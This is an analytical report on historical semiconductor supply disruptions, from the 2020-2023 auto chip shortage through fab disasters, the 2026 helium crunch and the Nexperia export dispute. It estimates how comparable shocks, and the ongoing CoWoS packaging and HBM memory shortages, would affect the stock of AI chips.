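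The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that fabs used over 90 per cent of their capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. It cited the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 report, but that report puts overall use only at well above 80 per cent, with some fabs between 90 and 100. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® Graphics* (2022) gives 97.2 per cent for 2021, on a measure that includes testing and assembly as well as wafer production. Fabs were running unusually hard by any of these figures, since the industry treats 80 per cent as full use in the long term to allow for machine maintenance.

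Estimates of lost car production vary. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) reports losses of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The forecasting firm AutoForecast Solutions estimated 10.5 million in 2021, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Microchip Supply Shortage Continues to Hamper Vehicle Production* (2022), and nearly 4.4 million in 2022, according to EMKAY's *Microchip Shortage*. The U.S. Department of Commerce put the loss in 2021 at nearly 8 million cars and cited an estimate of more than $210 billion in lost revenue.

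Each estimate of lost production depends on a baseline, because unbuilt cars can't be counted. S&P Global Mobility compares carmakers' announcements of lost output with its own estimates of what they had planned. Its figure for 2021 equals about 11 per cent of the 88 million vehicles built in 2019. The loss was largest in the third quarter of 2021, at 3.5 million vehicles, or about 16 per cent of average quarterly production in 2019. Forecasts made during the shortage were also uncertain. In January 2022, Choo (2022) reported a projection that the shortage would reduce production by 5.7 million vehicles that year, well above both later estimates.

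### Record output and missing parts

The table compares world chip production with the lost vehicles. Wafer area is the area of silicon that suppliers shipped to chipmakers. It measures physical production better than sales do, because sales also rise with prices.

| Year | World chip sales ($ billion) | Silicon wafer area (million square inches) | Vehicles lost: S&P Global Mobility | Vehicles lost: AutoForecast Solutions |
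|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 412.3 | 11,810 | – | – |
| 2020 | 440.4 | 12,407 | – | – |
| 2021 | 555.9 | 14,165 | Over 9.5 million | 10.5 million |
| 2022 | 574.1 | 14,713 | 3 million | Nearly 4.4 million |
| 2023 | 526.8 | 12,602 | 0.5 million (first half) | – |

The wafer figures come from SEMI, as printed in Circuits Assembly's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023* (2024). In 2021, the worst year for carmakers, wafer area grew 14 per cent, world chip sales grew 26 per cent, and the number of chips sold reached a record 1.15 trillion. The chips that carmakers lacked were a tiny share of world output. S&P Global Mobility estimates that the average car contained $500 worth of chips in 2020. At that price, complete sets for 9.5 million cars would have cost $4.75 billion, less than 1 per cent of world chip sales in 2021, and most of the unfinished cars probably lacked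 only a few of their chips.

Carmakers and their suppliers bought more chips in 2021 than before. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that chip sales for cars rose 37.9 per cent that year, to $69.1 billion, though carmakers still built fewer vehicles than in 2019. Higher prices and the growing number of chips in each car explain some of the increase. Buyers may also have stockpiled some chips while they waited for others, because a factory can't finish a car if even one chip is missing.

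Most of the scarce chips were older types. Manufacturers label each generation of chip-making technology with a length in nanometres (nm), using smaller numbers for newer generations. The Commerce Department's survey identified three groups of chips in short supply: microcontrollers (simple processors that run a single device), analog chips (which manage power or handle signals from the physical world) and optoelectronic chips (used in sensors and switches). Its examples ranged from 40 nm to 800 nm, whereas Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time, the A100, was made on a 7 nm process. The main bottleneck was wafer production capacity, and most investment in new capacity was going to more advanced chips.

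Carmakers were also poorly placed to get priority. They had given up their orders in 2020, and chipmakers earned far more from smartphones than from vehicles, as Choo noted. According to KPMG's *Global semiconductor industry outlook 2022* (2022), buyers in gaming, mobile devices and infrastructure fared better because they had more sophisticated and better-prepared supply chains. Carmakers then put scarce chips into their most profitable models, raised prices and cut discounts, and some earned higher profits on fewer cars.

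Indirect evidence suggests that the shortage affected data-centre GPUs less than it affected cars. The Commerce Department's list of scarce chip types includes none that resembles a GPU, KPMG counts infrastructure among the better-supplied sectors, and sales of chips for computers rose another 23 per cent in 2021. Individual buyers could still have faced long waits.

### How long the shortage lasted

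Average lead times peaked about two years after the cancellations of spring 2020, or slightly sooner in the LevaData series. Vehicle losses peaked earlier, in the third quarter of 2021. An analyst looking only at lead times would have thought the shortage was still getting worse in early 2022, when carmakers were already past their worst quarter.

Lead times took longer to return to normal. TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* found that in the fourth quarter of 2023, eight groups of car chips were back to their pre-pandemic level of under 16 weeks, but five were not. Embedded processors and controllers still took almost 22 weeks. By this measure, the shortage lasted more than three and a half years for the slowest groups, even though carmakers had largely adapted by mid-2023.

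New capacity is harder to date because it opened gradually. Chipmakers invested over $166 billion in 2022, having never invested more than $115 billion in a year before 2021. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected world fab capacity to grow 30 per cent from 2020 to the end of 2022. The Commerce Department expected some of the announced projects to start production in the second half of 2022, over two years after the cancellations. Entirely new fabs take longer. If Intel's plant in Ohio, announced in early 2022, took the four to five years that Epoch AI estimates for a new leading-edge fab, it would open in 2026 or 2027.

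The extra output of 2021 therefore came largely from running existing fabs harder. Raising use from 80 to 95 per cent of capacity increases output by 19 per cent without new machines. Much of the new capacity arrived when demand was already weakening. Wafer shipments fell 14.3 per cent in 2023, which SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023* (2024) attributed to weaker demand and customers running down their stocks. Falling demand was a large part of why the shortage ended, so the shortage's length is a poor guide to how long an industry needs to end one by adding capacity.

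The glut affected only some types of chip. World chip sales fell 8.2 per cent in 2023, but sales of automotive integrated circuits rose 23.7 per cent (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year*, 2024). Memory sales fell 28.9 per cent and microcontroller sales rose 11.4 per cent (Semiconductor Industry Association, *2024 Factbook*, 2024).

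### How far the episode carries over to AI chips

World chip sales are a poor guide to AI chip sales. In 2023 the total fell, but quarterly sales of AI computing power grew nearly sixfold, based on Epoch AI's figures. A forecast that cut AI chip sales in proportion to the general downturn would have been badly wrong. Industry totals were also misleading in 2021, when chip output reached a record but carmakers still didn't have enough chips.

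The order in which buyers received chips in 2021 suggests that AI companies would be favoured in another shortage. A B300 sells for about $43,000, so its designer can pay more for a wafer than a microcontroller maker can. But buyers willing to pay more may still not get chips. The Commerce Department's figures imply that each missing car cost its maker about $26,000 in revenue, so carmakers had good reason to pay many times the usual price for the last missing part. Some still couldn't get it, because fabs were full and they could not easily substitute another chip, which would have to fit the car's design and pass qualification tests. AI chips are at least as hard to substitute, since they need particular memory and packaging as well as advanced processors.

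A shortage of cheap parts could also delay AI data centres. Servers contain power-management chips, and the Commerce Department found that analog chips for power management were scarce. The makers of chip-making machines also ran short of chips during the shortage, so a lack of older types of chips can delay the expansion of new fabs. A scenario that covers only GPUs and their memory would miss both effects.

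The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of car chips. During the pandemic, nearly all of the car industry's chip suppliers ran short at the same time, which S&P Global Mobility describes as unusual; earlier shortages tended to involve one supplier or one type of component. A disruption at TSMC alone would be enough to cause a shortage of AI chips. TSMC also has less room to increase output from its existing fabs than chipmakers had in 2020, because its 3 nm lines are already full.

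AI companies may suffer less from the bullwhip effect because fewer firms sit between a large cloud company and TSMC than between a car buyer and a maker of microcontrollers. But AI companies can still place duplicate orders, which would make a baseline estimated from order books too high.

Longer lead times do not necessarily delay growth in the world's stock of AI chips by the same amount. Between 2019 and 2022 the average wait for a chip grew by about 14 weeks, while output reached a record. A company that planned to grow its stock of AI chips 2.5 times a year would own 22 per cent fewer than planned if all its chips arrived 14 weeks late. But if the factories kept to their schedules, other buyers would get those chips and the world stock would not change.

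Carmakers' losses give a better indication of the shortage's depth. On S&P Global Mobility's figures, car production fell roughly 11 per cent short of its baseline in one year and 3 per cent short the next. If AI chip sales fell short by the same percentages, then at baseline growth of 2.5 times a year, the stock would be 6.6 per cent below its baseline after the first year and under 5 per cent below after the second. Each shortfall amounts to a delay of less than a month. If sales instead stayed 11 per cent below their baseline indefinitely, the stock's shortfall would approach 11 per cent, a delay of about six and a half weeks.

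Carmakers put their scarce chips into their most profitable models, so their revenue held up better than their output. Nvidia could respond similarly to a wafer shortage by cutting its weaker chips first, so making 11 per cent fewer AI chips could reduce their total computing power by less than 11 per cent.

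## Earthquakes, floods, fires and lost materials

The shortage of 2020 to 2023 built up slowly, and buyers' own decisions caused much of it. Accidents and disasters are easier to model as scenarios because they start on a known date and remove a known plant or material. Since 1993, several have cut off a large part of the supply of something chipmakers need. Some fabs were working again within three days, while others took more than half a year. Neither the severity of the disaster nor the share of supply lost explains much of this difference.

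### Earthquakes and power cuts

On 21 September 1999 a major earthquake stopped production at Hsinchu, a science park in Taiwan with 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's. TSMC (1999) reported within hours that its buildings, water and ventilation had withstood the earthquake, but the park had no normal electricity. TSMC (1999) later added that standby power was not enough to run the machines but had let staff shut them down in an orderly way, which protected them.

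TSMC's production recovered after its electricity supply returned. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC received a quarter of its usual power on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Wafer output was 20 per cent of normal on the fifth day and 90 per cent on the eighth. If output rose steadily between those dates, TSMC lost about six days of production, or 1.6 per cent of its annual output.

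TSMC's rival UMC had 90 per cent of its machines working by 27 September. UMC (1999) expected the power cut to reduce that month's revenue by about 25 per cent. It had to replace quartz furnace tubes, which hold wafers while they are heated, and expected to scrap less than 10 per cent of the wafers in production. Memory prices jumped after the earthquake, but world chip sales still grew by almost a fifth that year.

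The earthquake near Hualien on 3 April 2024 did even less damage. TSMC (2024) put its magnitude at 7.2, but the shaking at the company's fabs reached only 5 on Taiwan's intensity scale. Over 70 per cent of TSMC's machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). DIGITIMES reported that in the newest fabs over 80 per cent were running after ten hours. The power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged, so TSMC lost mainly unfinished wafers. After insurance, the earthquake cost the company about NT$3 billion (US$92 million). TSMC (2024) reported that its revenue for the quarter still rose 10.3 per cent from the previous quarter, to $20.82 billion.

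The regions that shook hardest had leading-edge capacity of more than 200,000 wafers a month, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines* (2024) reports that Nvidia's chips came from a 4 nm line further south, where staff did not have to evacuate and some machines stopped only for inspection. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix still stopped quoting memory prices, although Samsung and SK Hynix make no DRAM in Taiwan. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible* explains that the pause had little lasting effect because buyers held plenty of memory and demand was weak.

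Power cuts alone have sometimes stopped fabs for longer than earthquakes have. In June 2019 a 13-minute cut hit five fabs at Yokkaichi in Japan and reduced the supply of flash memory, according to SemiMedia. In February 2021, during a freeze in Texas, the local utility cut power to fabs in Austin owned by Samsung, NXP and Infineon. Power returned within days, but Samsung's fab, which had about 5 per cent of the world's contract capacity for 300 mm wafers, did not get close to normal output until the end of March. NXP lost about a month of production. After a shutdown, a fab has to restore its clean air, pure water and gases, then test each machine before it can process wafers again.

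### Fires and floods

Recovery takes months when machines need replacing. On 19 March 2021 plating equipment caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, which makes nearly a third of the world's microcontrollers for cars. The fire burned for five and a half hours and damaged 23 machines, though it reached only about 5 per cent of the clean room, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Renesas semiconductor fab returns to 88 percent capacity after fire*.

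Production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. Renesas (2021) reported that capacity was back to 88 per cent by the end of May and that the last replacement machine arrived on 27 May. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) gives 24 June, 97 days after the fire, as the date of full production, and the third week of July as the expected time for shipments to return to normal. If output rose steadily between these dates, the line lost about 55 days of production, or 15 per cent of a year's output.

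On 30 March, eleven days after the fire, Renesas's chief executive predicted that it would take at least 100 days to return to normal production, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas could take about 100 days to reach normal production*. The forecast was accurate to within a few days, probably because Renesas knew by then which machines it had to replace.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had disrupted the same factory more severely, stopping production until 1 June. Supply returned to its earlier level only at the end of September. At the time, Renesas held about 40 per cent of the world market for car microcontrollers. Carmakers sent their own staff to help with repairs, up to 2,500 people a day, and the factory restarted earlier than Renesas had first expected.

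Later in 2011, floods in Thailand reached factories that made hard drives and their parts. Thailand assembled around 40 per cent of the world's drives. Western Digital, the largest producer there, restarted after about seven weeks but took most of a year to regain full capacity. Seagate's factories stayed dry, but it ran short of parts because some of its suppliers had flooded. World shipments fell by nearly 30 per cent from the third quarter to the fourth, and average drive prices rose by a similar percentage. Shipments for the whole of 2011 were also lower than in 2010, which makes the floods the clearest example here of a disaster that reduced a product's yearly world output.

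A plant that restarts soon after a disaster may still take months to recover fully, so treating the restart as the end of the interruption can understate its length. In September 2013, a fire closed SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made almost one sixth of the world's DRAM (Wang, 2013, *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*). IndustryWeek reported that some production resumed after three days, but that the company could not yet say when the plant would be fully working again. Full recovery took months, and DRAM prices rose in the meantime.

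### Resin, wafers and neon

A chip plant can also stop because it has run out of a material. On 4 July 1993 an explosion closed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made epoxy resin for the plastic housings of chips. Gas leaking from a solvent-recovery drum exploded while workers were trying to bring it under control, according to the accident study *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*. The plant made more than half the world's supply of the resin, and Sumitomo had a one-month stockpile, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993).

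Tech Monitor reported that most chipmakers held one or two months' supply, and put the lost share of supply at 60 per cent. If stocks cover s months of use and a fraction f of supply is lost, they run out after s/f months. Sumitomo's stockpile was one month of its own output, or 0.6 months of world use. Adding this to the chipmakers' stocks gives a world total of 1.6 to 2.6 months. Divided by 0.6, that is 2.7 to 4.3 months, so stocks would have run out between late September and mid-November.

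Other producers in Japan and Taiwan raised their output, which made the stocks last longer. One of Sumitomo's two lines was also relatively undamaged. Tech Monitor reported that a chemicals analyst briefed by Sumitomo still expected shortages from early November. Sumitomo resumed production four to five months after the explosion, just in time to prevent shortages. Fear of a shortage had already raised the price of memory chips, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. The industry still expected its sales to grow 29 per cent that year.

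The 2011 earthquake in Japan closed two plants, owned by Shin-Etsu and MEMC, that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. They restarted within about six weeks, and chipmakers used their stocks of wafers in the meantime. The area of silicon shipped worldwide fell by about 3 per cent that year, but demand for chips also weakened in the second half, so the earthquake explains at most part of the fall.

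Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 closed two companies that purified about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of many lithography machines. Neon prices rose severalfold. Chipmakers drew on their stockpiles and bought from China, and South Korea began producing its own neon. World wafer shipments set a record that year.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The 2026 helium shortage is a more recent and harder test, because fabs had no alternative gas to switch to. They use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry other gases. Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar around the beginning of March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. Qatar had produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, about 63 million of 190 million cubic metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct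 threat*. The article reported that prices rose by 40 to 100 per cent in March and predicted that the shortage would affect chip factories within weeks.

East Asian chipmakers were especially exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea had bought 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). The shortage worsened when Russia restricted its helium exports in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*) and China banned its own on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*).

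The helium supply was still cut off in November. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that spot prices had tripled and that Qatar expected repairs at Ras Laffan to take at least three years. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

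TSMC's results are stronger evidence than one expert's impression. ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026) reported that the company's finance chief said in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 16.2 per cent from the previous quarter, to $46.7 billion, and that the company raised its forecast of growth for 2026 to about 44 per cent. Higher prices can explain some of this growth, but TSMC could hardly have achieved it if its advanced fabs had been short of helium.

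Chipmakers coped partly because they use only about a fifth of the world's helium. The two thirds of supply that remained was more than three times what they needed, and they could pay more for it than most other users. A University of Chicago laboratory, by contrast, was offered half of what it had used the year before. American helium exports rose 70 per cent, and the United States became the leading supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the American share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to almost 60 per cent in the first half of 2026.

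Chipmakers also used some of their stocks, so their output through November doesn't prove they could manage indefinitely. Smaller firms have less protection. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, one of which has begun rationing.

The war in the Middle East also threatened the electricity supply of Taiwan, whose power stations burn imported natural gas. *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that in April the authorities had secured enough gas to last at least until May and were looking for more. TSMC expected no power problems in the near term, and its later growth suggests that it had no serious ones.

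### Nexperia

Governments caused the interruption at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. The Dutch government took control of important company decisions on 30 September 2025. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October (Just Auto, *Honda halts Mexico car production*). One plant in Dongguan had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

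Nexperia has only about 5 per cent of the market for discrete car chips (chips with a single function, such as a transistor) by revenue, but a far higher share by number of chips, according to Choo. *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban* (Crellin, 2025) gives one estimate that Nexperia supplies 49 per cent of the electronic components in Europe's car industry.

China announced exemptions on 1 November, four weeks after the restrictions began. Honda had halted a Mexican plant and cut output in the United States and Canada, and it planned to return to regular production in North America on 24 November, according to MotorBiscuit. Three of Honda's plants in China stayed closed until 19 January, according to Reuters' *Honda Extends China Plant Closures on Nexperia Chip Shortages* (2026). Honda lowered its worldwide sales forecast for the year by 280,000 cars, to 3.34 million,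 but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes the cut partly to weak demand in Asia. The chip shortage accounted for about 110,000 of the 280,000 cars, all in North America, based on figures in SemiMedia.

The exemptions did not restore the old supply chain, because Nexperia's Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants. Wingtech expected the wafer gap to start narrowing only in the second half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). In November 2026 the head of the Chinese unit claimed that lead times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, but the unit was still switching products to Chinese wafers, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

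### Restart times compared

The table compares the main cases. "Restart" means the first renewed production or, for Nexperia, the first permission to export. A dash means there is no firm figure.

| Event | Supply hit | Restart | Full output | Prices | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo explosion, 1993 | 50–60% of world chip resin | 4–5 months | – | Memory chips rose | Chip sales rose |
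| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | 28 fabs at Hsinchu | About 5 days | 90% on day 8 (TSMC) | Memory chips rose | Chip sales rose |
| Japan earthquake, 2011: wafers | About 25% of world silicon wafers | About 6 weeks | About 4 months | – | Wafer area fell 3% |
| Japan earthquake, 2011: Naka | Main plant of a firm with about 40% of car microcontrollers | 12 weeks | Over 6 months | – | – |
| Thai floods, 2011 | About 40% of world hard drives | 7 weeks (Western Digital) | Most of a year | Drives rose nearly 30% | Drive shipments fell |
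| SK Hynix fire, 2013 | Almost 1/6 of world DRAM | 3 days | Months | DRAM rose | – |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | About 5% of contract 300 mm capacity (Samsung) | Weeks | About 6 weeks | – | Wafer area rose 14% |
| Naka fire, 2021 | One line of a firm with nearly 1/3 of car microcontrollers | 29 days | 97 days | – | Wafer area rose 14% |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | – | – | Neon rose several times over | Wafer area rose 4% |
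| Hualien earthquake, 2024 | Over 200,000 leading-edge wafers a month | Within 10 hours | 3 days | Quotes paused | TSMC's sales rose |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 5% of car discretes by revenue | 4 weeks | Incomplete after 13 months | – | Honda's sales forecast fell 8% |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | About 1/3 of world helium | Still cut off in November | At least 3 years | Helium tripled | TSMC expects sales to rise 44% |

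Among the materials, resin, neon and helium had the largest losses by share, but none of these losses measurably reduced world chip output. Nexperia's share by revenue was much smaller, yet its customers stopped assembly lines within weeks. A scenario that multiplied the lost share by the length of the outage would therefore have ranked these cases by severity almost in reverse.

### What separated days from months

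How long fabs took to recover depended most on whether their machines were damaged. In the Hualien earthquake, TSMC lost wafers in progress, which it could replace by starting new ones. After its 2021 fire, Renesas had to find 23 replacement machines, and the last arrived ten weeks later. A leading-edge fab might wait 12 to 18 months for new machines, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a fire that destroyed its EUV machines could close a line for over a year unless TSMC moved machines from another fab.

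For materials, the outcome depended on whether stocks lasted until other suppliers could step in. If a chipmaker has s months' stock and loses a fraction f of its supply, and other producers replace a fraction r of that loss, the stock lasts s/(f(1 − r)) months. A chipmaker with two months' stock that loses 88 per cent of its helium would run out after 2.3 months. If other producers replaced three quarters of the loss, the stock would last about nine months. A second supplier is therefore most useful while the buyer still has stock left.

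Changing suppliers also takes time because buyers requalify, or test, a replacement before using it in a product. Denso, a large maker of car parts, could replace 99 per cent of its Nexperia chips with general-purpose chips from other companies, according to DIGITIMES. Replacing the other 1 per cent required design changes, which Denso had to check with its customers. Its stocks kept its factories running during the transition, but a company without such stocks could have had to stop production for lack of that 1 per cent.

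Requalification is a greater problem for AI chips. Helium from Wyoming, once purified, works as well as helium from Qatar, and customers can switch from one standard transistor to another. But an AI processor designed for TSMC's 3 nm process would have to be redesigned before Samsung or Intel could make it. AI companies therefore have no second supplier for these processors in the short term, and they depend on existing stocks and on how fast TSMC can repair its fabs.

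Growth in AI demand has also reduced the spare capacity that helped other buyers in earlier shortages. In November 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to AI products, according to CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*. AI servers also need these basic chips.

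### Which episodes people remember

Lists like this one mostly contain events that made the news, usually because they hit a well-known company or raised prices. TSMC lost NT$5.3 billion after insurance to earthquakes in the first quarter of 2025, well above the NT$3 billion it lost to the Hualien earthquake, according to its annual report, but the early 2025 earthquakes are much less famous. TrendForce estimated in *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* that another earthquake, on 27 December 2025, had a negligible effect on quarterly output. Averaging only the remembered cases would overestimate the damage from a typical earthquake.

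The list has the opposite problem for catastrophes, because none of these events destroyed a leading-edge fab. Recovery from such a loss could take longer than any recovery in the table. Fabs have used EUV machines for mass production only since 2019, and seven years without losing such a fab is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk of losing one were 35 per cent a year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of no loss in seven years. The true risk is surely far lower, but evidence for that has to come from building standards, fire protection and the history of older fabs.

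### The same shocks applied to AI chips

The next table estimates how these shocks would change the stock of AI chips if each one first reduced sales on 1 January 2027. The stock would then be about 53 million H100e, and baseline sales would be growing 2.5-fold a year. The table assumes that sales return to the old baseline when the interruption ends.

| Shock repeated | Assumed loss of AI chip sales | Shortfall at the end | Delay at the end | Shortfall one year later |
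|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | 90% of sales for about six days in total | 1.3% | 5 days | 0.5% |
| Naka fire, 2021 | A site with one third of sales follows Naka's recovery | 4% | 16 days | 1.6% |
| Thai floods, 2011 | 30% for three months, then a steady six-month recovery | 9% | 5 weeks | 4% |
| Naka earthquake closure, 2011 | 90% for 82 days, then a steady four-month recovery | 24% | 3.5 months | 9% |

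The worst of these scenarios is a repeat of the 2011 Naka closure at all of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. By late July 2027, the world would have about 21 million fewer H100e than the 88 million in the baseline. This assumption is severe because TSMC's advanced fabs are in several cities on Taiwan's west coast, so an earthquake that badly damaged one might spare the others. If only one site, with a third of AI chip sales, closed in the same way, the shortfall would be about 9 per cent and the delay would be five weeks.

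The assumption about recovery is optimistic because Renesas only had to return to its old output, while AI chip sales would have to catch up with a baseline that had grown by two thirds in the meantime. If the damage also stopped TSMC from expanding, sales in late July would only be back to January's level, and the stock's shortfall would keep growing towards 40 per cent, equivalent to a delay of almost seven months.

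Destroying one important fab could reduce the stock of AI chips as much as temporarily closing all of them. If a site that accounts for a third of AI chip sales were closed for 15 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the time needed to obtain new machines, the stock would end up 23 per cent below the baseline and 3.4 months behind it. The 15 months do not include the time needed to rebuild the clean room and to install and test the new machines.

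## The shortage of AI chip packaging and memory since 2023

AI chips have been scarce since 2023 because demand has grown faster than supply, not because a disaster closed the plants that make them. Packaging ran short first, then memory, and in 2026 TSMC's most advanced wafers. The shortage kept the stock of AI chips from growing as fast as buyers wanted, but the stock kept growing and nearly tripled in 2025.

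### Packaging

CoWoS packaging connects an AI processor to its memory through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 98 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

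The table shows how fast supply grew at each of the three scarce steps, on figures that Epoch AI estimated or collected from analysts.

| Year | CoWoS capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | HBM market ($ billion) | TSMC's 3 nm output (thousand wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 18 | 712 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 35 | 1,278 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) | – | – |

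As TSMC expanded, the four companies' share of CoWoS capacity fell to 83 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed near 85 per cent for the rest of the year. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026. Packaging's share of spending on AI chip components fell from 19 to 15 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory's share rose from 52 to 63 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

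In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called CoWoS tight but easing. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't produce. Other firms can also do some of the packaging. Nvidia hired Amkor to package H200s for China, and some Google and Amazon chips use a rival process from Intel. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) still described CoWoS capacity as tight. The two accounts are compatible, because packaging lines can be full even when another step limits output.

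### High-bandwidth memory

HBM became scarcer while the packaging shortage eased. Epoch AI estimates that the four chip designers bought about 66 per cent of the world's HBM in 2024, 90 per cent in 2025 and 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. They made more chips and put more memory in each, from 80 gigabytes of HBM in an H100 to 288 in a B300. American export controls also removed most Chinese buyers from the market. By May 2026 all three large HBM makers had effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

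HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM (the working memory in computers and phones) to store the same amount of data. Blaze Media's *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop* (2026) describes how makers grind the dies thin, pierce them with thousands of tiny vertical connections and stack them eight or twelve high. The connections take up area that could have stored data, and a fault in one layer can spoil the stack. If an HBM die needs twice the area per bit and 97 per cent of layers survive stacking, then 69 per cent of twelve-layer stacks work, and each usable bit takes 2.9 times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM.

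Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, and to rise further in 2027. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach without discarding many chips.

High prices for ordinary DRAM have made HBM less attractive to produce. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for computers, had a contract price of $48 in September 2026, or $3 per gigabit, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. The market research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM4, the DDR5 wafer brings in 1.6 to 3 times as much money at these prices. AI companies that want more HBM may have to pay memory makers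 considerably more to switch wafers to it.

### Ordinary memory

AI data centres need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each central processor has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. As HBM took most of the new wafer capacity, the contract price of a DDR5 DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. World DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 24.5 per cent more than in the second, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Much of the increase came from higher prices.

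Ellis writes in *The global memory shortage* that standard DRAM takes more than 40 weeks to arrive, compared with an average of about 27 weeks for chip orders at the 2022 peak. However, Ellis gives no source for the 40-week figure and works for a company that services data-centre hardware.

Estimates of supply also conflict. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters, but TrendForce found that shipments were still growing. Han's sources may have meant the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts. TrendForce is the better guide to total output because it tracks the manufacturers' results.

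Memory prices could affect the stock of AI chips even if the chips are available. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027. Memory would account for 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. On those figures, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall by 9 per cent.

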